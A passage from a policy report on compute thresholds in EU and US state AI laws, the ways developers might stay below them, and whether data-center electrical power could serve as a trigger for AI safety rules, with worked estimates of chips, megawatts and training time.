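The simplest way to stay below the line is to report a false number. Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, calls secretly training a frontier model "vanishingly unlikely". A company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model while lying to the government, with a good chance of getting caught.

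Transformer's argument is convincing for the largest developers, which have a great deal to lose and thousands of employees who might talk. It is less convincing near the EU threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, compared with $70 million for 10^26, and computing has become cheaper since. Many companies can spend $7 million without attracting much attention. A company could also report a lower figure without hiding a project or lying outright, by using the lower of two reasonable estimates and leaving out whatever is in dispute. Transformer's argument does not rule this out.

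A group of companies could also divide a model's training among themselves. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. This would not help them in the EU, because the original model is already over the EU threshold and the sister company, having used more than a third of the original compute, becomes a provider with top-tier duties of its own. Under the EU guidelines, any work that others do on a developer's behalf also counts as the developer's own.

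The state laws are more vulnerable. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, so it is a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, and neither company has. The laws combine affiliates' revenue, but the definition of a frontier developer has no similar rule for compute. A court might well treat the two companies as one person if they had planned this together. No developer seems to have tried this publicly, and the largest ones would gain little, since they probably have other models above the threshold.

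Distillation has a much longer record. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects examples of small "student" models that learned from the outputs of larger "teachers". Microsoft's Orca learned from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, Meta's LLaMA 2 7B. These comparisons overstate the savings from distillation, because a student that takes less compute than its teacher is often also weaker. In one experiment that compared distilled and ordinary models of equal ability, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute.

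Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher need not count toward the student. Harned describes how a company could use this by training a teacher above 10^25 operations, never offering it in the EU, and selling Europeans a student that is nearly as capable and below the threshold. Harned also gives the legal reply that high-impact capabilities put a model in the EU's top tier whatever its compute. This safeguard depends on somebody noticing the student and testing it.

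Under state laws, whether distillation keeps a company below the threshold depends largely on who owns the teacher model. A developer that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, even if it sells only the student. A company that distills someone else's model, by paying for access and collecting its answers, may never come near the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume reusing a model in this way reduces the training compute a developer needs by a factor of up to ten. Under that rule, a student model trained with 1.1 × 10^24 operations could count as one trained with 1.1 × 10^25. But a 60 percent saving corresponds to a factor of only 2.5, and the savings they list vary too widely to support a single multiplier. The rule would also cover many small models whose only connection to the frontier is that they learned a narrow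 task, such as writing emails, from a more capable model.

A company can also start from a model whose weights are public and train it further. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Nearly all such changes are minor, but Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a model's results on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the compute originally used to train it. They also discuss model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a finished model and continues training. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train a new model of the larger size.

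It was once unclear whether the US threshold counted fine-tuning at all. Later state laws fixed this for a developer that keeps training its own model, since they use the cumulative total. Gaps remain when another company continues the training. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. But the second company has used less than a third of the original compute, so under the guidelines it is not a provider, and the first company stayed below the threshold. Neither company has to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative.

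Pistillo and Villalobos would set the limit for fine-tuning at 15 percent of the original compute. They calculate that about 14.4 percent more compute is the smallest increase that reliably improves a model's predictions. Their limit would catch the company in this example. However, the limit is based on general improvement, and a model can become much better at one dangerous task with far less training.

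Decentralized training, which spreads a run across many sites, does not lower a model's compute total under the laws, because they count the operations behind a model wherever they take place. It does make a large run harder to detect, and it would matter more to a law that applied to individual sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips in several continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Even if a model of that size trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would use 6 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the EU threshold, though the techniques will presumably improve.

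### Moving computation from training to use

A developer can make up for less training by using more compute on each answer, for example by having the model reason longer or generate a thousand answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about 99 percent of the training compute. For mathematics and programming, they think the figure can reach 99.9 percent or more, but only with at least 100,000 times more compute per answer.

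In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately, but might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. The second model would be below even the EU threshold. Ansari found that the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach do not cover compute used after training. The state definitions also count only training compute.

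Cost discourages this in ordinary products, because a company with millions of users can't easily afford to make every answer a hundred times more expensive. But someone who needs only a few answers, such as an attacker looking for one way into a bank's network, could easily pay for a thousand times as much work on each. For the 200-billion-parameter model, an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. An answer with a thousand times as much work takes 4 × 10^17, roughly a hundred-millionth of the compute for the original training run.

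Transformer suggests that legislators could also count reinforcement learning or even inference. The states and the EU already count reinforcement learning. Inference is more difficult because the developer does not know in advance how customers will use the model. A total for all users would measure popularity, and for a widely used model it can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A limit on each answer would address the problem more directly, but a user could get around it by asking many times. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to convert extra inference into equivalent training compute. That would give up one of the threshold's main advantages, that a developer can know before training whether it applies.

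Erben and colleagues would count inference during training, but they think inference by customers lies outside the purpose of a threshold for developers. This is consistent, but it means a model can stay below the threshold and still be dangerous when given more compute at inference. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model, but the states have no equivalent power.

### Checking a developer's figure

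Finally, Heim and Koessler say it is possible for outsiders to verify training compute, but regulators still rely on developers' own figures. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the EU, UK and former US schemes had an independent technical way to check whether a figure was right or whether a developer had left out an entire training run.

The most obvious check is to ask for two estimates of training compute, one based on the model and one on the hardware. Erben and colleagues recommend this and suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a company that used 1.8 × 10^25 operations could report 9 × 10^24 and avoid the EU's top tier while staying within the normal range of disagreement. The check also relies on the company's own inputs, which a dishonest company could adjust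 to make the two estimates agree.

Cloud companies have better evidence, because they know how many chips each customer rented and for how long. Suppose the developer in the example rented its 10,000 H100s. After the first 104 days, the cloud company could calculate from the bill that the chips could have performed 9 × 10^25 operations at full speed. At 20 to 60 percent utilisation, they would have performed between 1.8 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25. Without learning anything about the model, a regulator could conclude that a single training run on those chips had crossed the EU threshold but not the US one.

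The bill would be less useful after the reinforcement learning. It would cover about 307 days, and the same range of utilisation would put training compute anywhere from 5.3 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, with the US threshold in the middle. The regulator would need to know the actual utilisation and how much of the chips' time went to this model rather than to experiments or customers.

Software can help with the last of these. Researchers have built classifiers that recognize AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these classifiers as usable now where customers cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, and they become less accurate when a customer divides a run among several cloud companies.

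Cloud records also cover only rented chips. A developer that owns its data centers has no outside supplier whose records could contradict its own, and Google is both a developer and a cloud company. The EU also faces a jurisdiction problem because about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe. The Commission can demand documents from the developer, including a record of the compute the developer used. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act authorizes the Commission to get data from cloud companies, and suggest that developers could volunteer the cloud records as proof.

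A regulator could also compare a model's test results with its reported compute and investigate any model that seems too good for that amount. This is inexpensive and needs no access to the hardware, but the regulator couldn't tell from the results whether the developer had lied about its compute or found a better training method. Protecting whistleblowers may be more useful, because an engineer who worked on the training run would know which it was.

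Inspectors can already visit data centers, but they can't be there all the time. A meter on the chip could count its operations continuously. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's basic software could interfere with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates that the leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to become common. If work began now, they would become common sometime between about 2032 and 2034.

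## Facility power as a legal trigger

Utilities already meter every data center that buys power from the grid, while secure meters on AI chips may be years away. Utilities have long treated their biggest customers differently from households. As data centers have grown, governments have written laws that apply only above a certain number of megawatts.

Nearly all of these laws are about the grid or the environment. They determine who pays for new power lines, who has to switch off in an emergency, and who must report energy and water use. No law now in force in the US or the EU seems to use a facility's electrical power as a trigger for duties about the safety of AI models. The revoked Executive Order 14110 came closest, with a reporting rule for large computing clusters, but its threshold was based on computing speed rather than electrical power.

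Legislators have other reasons to care about data centers' electricity use. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Department of Energy finding that data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026) reports that voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections.

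### The federal grid-cost law

On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which is mainly a law about permits. It speeds up the approval of power lines, pipelines and solar farms and narrows environmental reviews (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, 2026). It also aims to make new AI data centers cover the electricity costs they add (Associated Press, *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays*, 2026).

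The cost rules apply to what the law calls computational-load customers. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) lists these as AI data centers, software-service facilities and cryptocurrency mines. The article calls the customers "eligible", and Edwards writes of "large" data centers, but neither gives a figure in megawatts. Both describe the law as covering facilities by type of business, so a cryptocurrency mine pays its share even though it has nothing to do with AI.

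A covered customer must pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to it. Before a utility builds or upgrades equipment for the customer's facility, it must get a financial guarantee or other funding from the customer. Ending the contract does not necessarily end the customer's responsibility. If a utility builds a $200 million power line for a data center and the customer leaves after three years, the customer may still owe its share of the line.

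It is less clear how far the law protects other customers. EconoTimes reports that utilities cannot charge them any additional retail costs tied to these facilities. Three weeks before the signing, Kircher and Cha, two academics who opposed the bill, found firm federal rules only for transmission, which makes up about 15 percent of a retail electricity bill, and mostly voluntary steps for states covering the other 85 percent. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) view the bill much more favorably in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, but they also describe the additional protections as policies that states could adopt. Unless the Senate's final amendments changed this, the EconoTimes report overstates the law's protections.

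Goggin and colleagues, who work for a power consultancy, estimate that under the transmission part of the bill, utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers, $35 billion more than under current policy. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, cites the same figures and says they cover a decade.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, has 90 days, until March 3, 2027, to propose the cost-sharing rules. *Congress notched the permitting reform win* (Camacho and Tamborrino, 2026) describes how much of the law depends on the agency, which will at times be able to override state governments.

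According to Heinrich's fact sheet, BAAJA will require utilities to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers. Anyone using power as a trigger for AI duties should then have better records than exist now, though sales figures can't show what the computers were doing.

Developers could also escape the bill by generating their own power with gas turbines on the site. Kircher and Cha warn that higher grid costs could push them to do this, and they found nothing in the bill to prevent it. In a law about grid costs this is partly reasonable, since a site that never uses the grid doesn't need new transmission lines. But a law about AI that counted only electricity bought from a utility would miss a site with its own turbines, however many chips it had. Such a law would have to count all the power a site uses, whatever the source.

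### States and grid operators

Texas's SB 6, enacted in 2025, applies to large loads, meaning one or more facilities at a single site with a combined peak demand of at least 75 megawatts. Stargate's developers are building its AI campus in Abilene to draw 1.2 gigawatts, sixteen times that threshold. The state's utility commission can lower the threshold.

A company that wants to connect a large load in Texas must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the land, and disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state. Texas requires this disclosure because developers often apply to connect the same project in several places but build it in only one, so the applications overstate future demand. A large load that connects after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the grid operator cut it off during an emergency.

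Florida's SB 484 covers any customer with an expected monthly peak of 50 megawatts or more at a single location. According to *Florida utility connection and power contracts for AI data centers*, utilities had until October 1, 2026 to file special rates that make these customers pay the full cost of serving them, including connection, new transmission and new generation. Other customers may not bear the risk that a data center fails to pay.

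The Florida law also has a security rule that bars utilities from knowingly supplying a large-load customer that is a foreign entity with ties to a country of concern, such as China or Russia. This could stop a Chinese AI company from running a 60-megawatt data center on utility power in Florida, and it would apply equally to a Chinese steel mill. A Chinese company that rented computers inside an American-owned data center would apparently be unaffected, because the utility's customer would be the American owner.

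Other states have chosen very different thresholds. According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, the thresholds in laws and bills that protect other customers range from 10 megawatts in South Dakota to 150 megawatts in Alabama. MultiState puts an average-sized data center at about 5 to 10 megawatts, so most data centers would fall below even the lowest threshold. A survey by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) lists Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri and Oregon among the states that require separate rates for very large customers. Oregon's law covers data centers that use, or can use, more than 20 megawatts.

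Grid operators set their own thresholds, which range from 10 to 75 megawatts according to *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers*. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed a national threshold. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he asked FERC to consider federal control over connecting loads above 20 megawatts directly to the transmission system. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing procedures or propose reforms.

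These numbers reflect how much load a local grid can handle. The 75-megawatt figure was not based on the risk that a larger site could train a dangerous model, and a state with a weaker grid has good reason to choose a lower one.

### The EU's half-megawatt line

The EU's threshold is much lower because its purpose is to collect statistics. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, the owner or operator of a data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report on it every year. Installed IT power is the total power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling. About fifty servers with eight H100 chips each would reach 500 kilowatts.

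The reports go to a European database and cover the site's energy and water use, its reuse of waste heat and its share of renewable energy. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The reports do not have to list which AI models a site trains or runs.

The same directive has a second threshold, based on a different measure, total rated energy input. A data center whose input exceeds one megawatt must use its waste heat, unless the operator can show that this is technically or economically unfeasible. Total input includes cooling, so a site with 900 kilowatts of servers could exceed one megawatt.

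Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes a draft addition to California's Public Resources Code with an even lower threshold. Under the draft, a single room can count as a data center if its IT equipment draws more than 10 kilowatts and more than 20 watts per square foot. One server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so this definition would cover many university server rooms.

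### Federal rules about AI facilities

Four federal instruments have singled out facilities because of the AI computing in them. Two of the four are still in force.

**Executive Order 14110.** Besides its threshold for models, this order had one for computing clusters. Any company that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power to the Commerce Department. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

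- its machines were in a single data center;
- they were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second;
- their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

The order set the network condition because chips that train one large model have to exchange data constantly. It therefore did not cover a warehouse of fast chips on slow connections, which would be a poor place to train a frontier model.

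The order's speed condition did not specify an arithmetic precision, so the number of chips needed to meet it depends on which precision is counted. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training, so 100,000 of them would reach 9.89 × 10^19, just under the threshold. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, so about 50,500 chips would be enough at that speed. The order's phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests that the higher speed counts.

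A cluster at the threshold could in theory reach 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in under twelve days. But the duties to report clusters and models fell on different companies. In the earlier example, company A, which owns a data center, would have reported the cluster, and company B, which rents it to train a model, would have reported the model. The Commerce Department could then have compared the two reports, so a company that trained a large model without reporting it would have risked detection unless the data center's owner also failed to report.

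In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed raising the network condition to 300 gigabits per second, but it never finalized the rule. The four states that adopted the order's threshold for models left out its threshold for clusters.

Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed on January 14, 2025, directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal land that private companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers". The order defined these as data centers capable of developing, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art. The definition had no megawatt figure.

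This order came closer than any law with a megawatt threshold to regulating AI models through the data centers that house them. Companies that leased federal sites were to meet security standards and work with the government on evaluating the national-security risks of the models there. But these duties were conditions of the lease, so a company that built an identical data center on private land would have had none of them.

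In July 2025 Trump revoked the January order and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, on faster permits. *Regulatory Intelligence Tracker*, an unofficial list of data center rules, shows the new order as in force. The new order does combine electrical power with AI, because it defines a data center project as a facility that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation.

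Projects that meet this threshold qualify for quicker federal reviews, possible financial support and access to federal land. Projects can also qualify in other ways, for instance if the sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending. Florida's sales tax exemption for data centers has a similar threshold, which now starts at 100 megawatts of IT load. Companies near these thresholds have a reason to exaggerate their power demand, but they would have a reason to understate it if the threshold triggered safety duties. Legislators could use these opposing incentives, because a developer that has told one agency its project needs 120 megawatts for AI would find it awkward to tell another that it needs 90.

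**The 2026 export rule.** Chinese developers have been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computers in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to limit this. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because it is an interim final rule, the department can still revise it.

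The export rule applies to the tenant that Florida's law misses. It depends on how much computing a data center supplies and who receives it. An electricity bill might help an inspector estimate the amount of computing, but not identify the recipient. The rule aims to keep computing power from Chinese companies, so it applies whether or not the customer's model is dangerous.

### Bills in Congress

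Members of Congress have put forward many more definitions, and they disagree about nearly every part of them.

The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) would regulate how private data centers get their power. It covers any company that owns, operates or maintains a data center with a power demand of 20 megawatts or more, or plans to within five years. The bill exempts data centers that federal agencies own or that contractors run for those agencies, so a site that trains military AI could be exempt regardless of size.

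Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would require operators to report each year on the electricity and water use of every data center with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts. It would also end bonus depreciation for AI data centers. This tax benefit lets a company deduct the cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years, which is valuable to businesses that spend billions of dollars on chips.

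The tax part of Warner's bill distinguishes AI data centers from others with a test based on 20 percent of the facility. Using a share is sensible because many data centers run AI alongside ordinary websites and databases, but the result of any such test depends on whether the share is of floor space, electricity or something else. AI servers use far more power per square foot than ordinary ones, so an AI hall that takes up 10 percent of the floor might use 40 percent of the electricity.

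Several bills set a threshold of 50 megawatts. A House bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer uses it for reporting. S. 4559, according to PolicyRisk, defines a "large load" as any site with a peak demand above 50 megawatts and would make such sites pay the full cost of the studies needed to connect them. The U.S. Senate's *protecting communities from data center impacts discussion draft*, by Senator Ed Markey, would require a certificate for data centers above 50 megawatts. Unusually, it also addresses evasion, by directing the Federal Communications Commission to add further criteria to the definition, including "anticircumvention provisions".

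The House's Ratepayer Protection Act shows why it matters whether a law covers all large customers or only data centers. An earlier version could apply to any project with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more, as E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reports. The narrower version, which covers only data centers, risked annoying data center and technology companies, which argue that the law should treat them like other large power users. They have a point about the grid, since an aluminum smelter that draws 100 megawatts needs much the same power lines as a data center that draws as much. State regulators would have to consider the bill's standard but could reject it, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

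Only one of these proposals makes AI safety a central concern. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt the construction of new AI data centers until Congress enacts national safeguards. The sponsors want these safeguards to protect people from harmful AI products, higher electricity bills and job losses. Because only Congress can meet this safety condition, a developer could not resume building by showing that its own models were safe. It could, however, keep training models in its existing data centers.

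### What the megawatts measure

The table compares the numerical triggers. BAAJA is not in it because the accounts of the law describe covered facilities by their business.

| Instrument | Threshold | What the number measures | Limited to AI? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW | IT equipment installed in a data center | No | In force |
| Florida SB 484 | 50 MW | Expected monthly peak at one location | No | In force |
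| Texas SB 6 | 75 MW | Combined peak of facilities at one site | No | In force |
| Executive Order 14318 | Over 100 MW | New load for AI | Yes | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | Maximum speed of connected machines in one data center | Yes | Revoked |
| GRID Act | 20 MW | Power demand of a data center | No | Proposed |
| Warner's S. 5054 | 25 MW | Peak demand of a data center | Only the tax part | Proposed |
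| S. 4559 | Over 50 MW | Peak demand of a site | No | Proposed |
| Markey's draft | Over 50 MW | Energy demand of a data center | No | Draft |

Two laws with the same megawatt threshold can cover different sites, because "megawatts" may refer to any of several quantities. Peak load is the highest power a site draws, averaged over a short interval such as 15 minutes so that a momentary spike doesn't count. Contracted power is the most the utility has agreed to supply. Installed power is what the site's equipment would draw if all of it ran at its rated maximum.

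Suppose a company fills a building with servers rated at 70 megawatts in total. Cooling and electrical losses could add 14 megawatts, for a possible maximum of 84. The equipment never all runs at its maximum at once, and the actual peak in the first year is 65 megawatts. The company plans to expand, so its contract allows it to draw 100. A 75-megawatt threshold would cover this site if the law used contracted power or the possible maximum for the whole building, but not if it used installed IT power or the actual peak.

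Contracted power and installed IT power have an advantage over actual peak power as triggers for an AI law. A utility knows the contracted figure before the building opens, often years before, and an inspector can check installed power against the equipment. The actual peak can be measured only once the site is running, and by then the company may have trained its model. Texas and Florida avoid this delay by asking how much power a customer expects to need. But forecasts can be too high or too low, and a company trying to avoid a safety law could start with a low one. The *GRID Act* refers only to "power demand", which leaves unclear which figure counts.

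The laws also differ in which facilities they count together. Texas combines all the facilities at one site, even if they have several connections to the grid. Florida applies its threshold to a single location, and the EU to a single data center. The *GRID Act* puts its duties on companies, but each data center has to reach 20 megawatts by itself. A company with ten 15-megawatt data centers in ten counties would be below the threshold, even though it used a total of 150 megawatts. That is reasonable if the concern is strain on the local grid, but it would be a gap in a law about AI if a company could train one model across several sites.

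Legislators also have to decide who owes the duty. BAAJA and the Florida law work through utilities and their customers, while the GRID Act names owners and operators. A developer that rents its computing power, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, may be none of these parties.

Only the two executive orders in the table depend on AI use throughout. The others cover cryptocurrency mines and video services as well as AI developers, and the Texas and Florida laws would also cover steel mills. Limiting a trigger to AI excludes these unrelated sites, but then an outsider can no longer check it by reading a meter, which is the main attraction of using electrical power. A cloud company can switch thousands of chips in an afternoon from serving videos to training a model, and the utility might not notice. To apply an AI test, a regulator would need the operator's records of what each tenant was running.

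## What a site's power shows about the AI inside it

Power limits how much computing a data center can do, although a power meter can't show what the computers are being used for. Anyone who knows how many megawatts a site uses can estimate how many chips it runs, and from that how long those chips would need to train a model of a given size.

### From megawatts to operations

Training compute = (site power ÷ power per chip) × chip speed × utilisation × time.

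A 100-megawatt site can run about 71,000 H100s, since each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40 percent utilisation, the chips perform about 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second and reach the states' threshold of 10^26 in about 40 days. A 20-megawatt site has a fifth as many chips and needs about 200 days. The two sites reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 4 and 20 days, respectively.

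The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100 is well supported. The chip itself uses 700 watts, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025). The company SMC measured an average of 9.5 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, and Nvidia gives a peak of 10.2 kilowatts, so each chip's share is 1.2 to 1.3 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to between 1.35 and 1.45 kilowatts.

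That total leaves out cooling. Patel and Nishball estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 405B takes 8.8 joules of electricity per token, including cooling. At the speed they measured, an H100 processes about 220 tokens per second, so each chip needs 1.9 kilowatts. If "100 megawatts" means everything the site draws, the site can power only about 52,000 H100s, and the run takes 55 days.

The length of a training run also depends on utilisation and arithmetic precision. Meta achieved 41 percent utilisation when it trained Llama 3 405B, while Patel and Nishball reached 54 percent with newer software, which would cut the 40 days to 30. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would then take 20 days. Reasonable assumptions therefore give anything from 20 to 55 days for the same site and chips.

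Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do about 1.7 times as much computation per megawatt as H100s. Each Blackwell chip in a GB200 system uses 1.2 kilowatts and performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to allow for the equipment around it, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt site could run 48,000 of these chips and reach 10^26 operations in 24 days, and a 20-megawatt site would take about 120 days.

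A fixed megawatt threshold therefore lets more computation through as chips improve. To reach 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer needs about 40 megawatts of H100s but only 24 megawatts of GB200s, so a 30-megawatt threshold would cover only the H100 site. The next generation will widen the gap. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin chip doubles Blackwell's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In early inference tests, a pre-production Rubin system produced about twice as much output per megawatt as the best Blackwell system at ordinary speeds.

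OpenAI's growth shows the same trend. It is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of power. That capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million over the same period. These estimates have wide error margins, but they imply that each megawatt provided about three quarters more computing power in 2025 than in 2023.

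Sites also differ at any one time in how much computing they get from each megawatt. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is the largest known AI data center by power. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists it as having 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. The Stargate site in Abilene has 824 megawatts but the equivalent of more than a million H100s. Epoch AI often infers the number of chips from the power, so this comparison partly reflects its assumptions about which chips each company uses.

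A site's power is more reliable for ruling out large training runs than for identifying them. Even with GB200s and 8-bit arithmetic, a one-megawatt site would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

### What power leaves out

One 100-megawatt site might be training a frontier model while another with identical chips answers customers' questions using a model somebody else trained.

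Across the industry, most of the energy seems to go to inference. *AI Inference Consumes 80-90% Energy, Driving Industry Collaboration* (Hart, 2026) cites a United Nations University estimate of 80 to 90 percent. *Powering AI* (Abreu) cites a 2023 paper that puts the share at up to 90 percent for systems in use. The leading developers devote a larger share of their resources to training and research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025, counting training as research. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* uses press reports of $4.1 billion for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of about 60 to 40 percent. These figures can all be right, since most organizations that run AI models never train a large one.

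Most research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* estimates that final runs took about 12 percent of the research compute of MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its video models, and describes this as close to OpenAI's share. If a developer uses half its compute for research and 12 percent of that for final runs, about 6 percent of its total compute goes to producing the models it releases.

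In principle, a utility could try to tell training from inference by the pattern of power demand. According to Abreu, training draws fairly predictable power for days or weeks, while inference varies with the number of users. But a developer can mix the two. An unnamed source told Axios for *AI's compute wars* (2026) that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. If a site served users by day and trained models by night, its demand might stay level. The classifiers that recognize training with 95 percent accuracy also use network traffic and chip activity, which a utility doesn't see.

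The customer may not be an AI company. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a paper mill, a hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, roughly half the total for the 96 AI data centers Epoch AI tracks.

Even when a site runs AI, outsiders may not know whose. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, often on secret terms, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it. The user may also not be a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

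Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google also sell access to other developers' models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may have no control over the chips running its model and so can't switch them to research. A law that attributed those chips' power to the developer would overstate what the developer could train.

### The argument for physical triggers

None of this prevents a government from using power to find the places where somebody *could* train a frontier model. The argument for doing so has four premises:

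1. A site large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide.
2. It takes a long time to build.
3. A utility, which has no stake in the model, meters its electricity.
4. The government can know about the site before training begins.

If all four are true, a regulator can go to every suitable site and ask who is using the chips, without waiting for developers to come forward.

The first premise is largely true of big sites. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, permits and satellite images. AI data centers produce so much heat that they usually have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, and most also have lines of backup generators and a nearby substation. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the computers' power. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated 210.5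 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

Its estimates are usually less precise than that. Epoch AI calculates that 80 percent of its figures for computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site it puts at 50 megawatts could easily be from 36 to 70, so the method can find a site but doesn't show whether it crosses a 50-megawatt threshold. Epoch AI once made a much larger error when it mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

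As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly on the United States, so the rest isn't necessarily hidden. A government with more staff and the power to demand documents could cover more, but it would have to work out some of the techniques for itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images.

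Smaller sites are much harder to find. The table combines the descriptions in *How to Catch a GPU* with the conversion above, assuming 1.4 kilowatts and 40 percent utilisation.

| H100s | Power | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | What an observer sees from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 29 days | 289 days | Cooling towers too big for the building |
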